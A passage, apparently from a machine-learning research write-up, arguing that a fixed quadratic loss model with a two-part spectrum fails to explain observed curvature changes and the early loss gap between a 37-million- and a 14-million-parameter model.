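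A two-part spectrum would still not explain other observations. The curvature along the direction of the updates peaked and began to fall before the slowdown, but a fixed quadratic has constant curvature along any given direction. The effect of model size also appears far too early. The 37-million-parameter model was already 0.76 ahead of the 14-million-parameter one by step 32, and the gap had shrunk to 0.43 by step 4,096. In a quadratic where a larger model only adds flatter modes, the two curves should coincide at first and separate once the smaller model approaches its limit. Part of the early gap may come from the training set-up, because a wider network can change its output more per step at the same learning rate.
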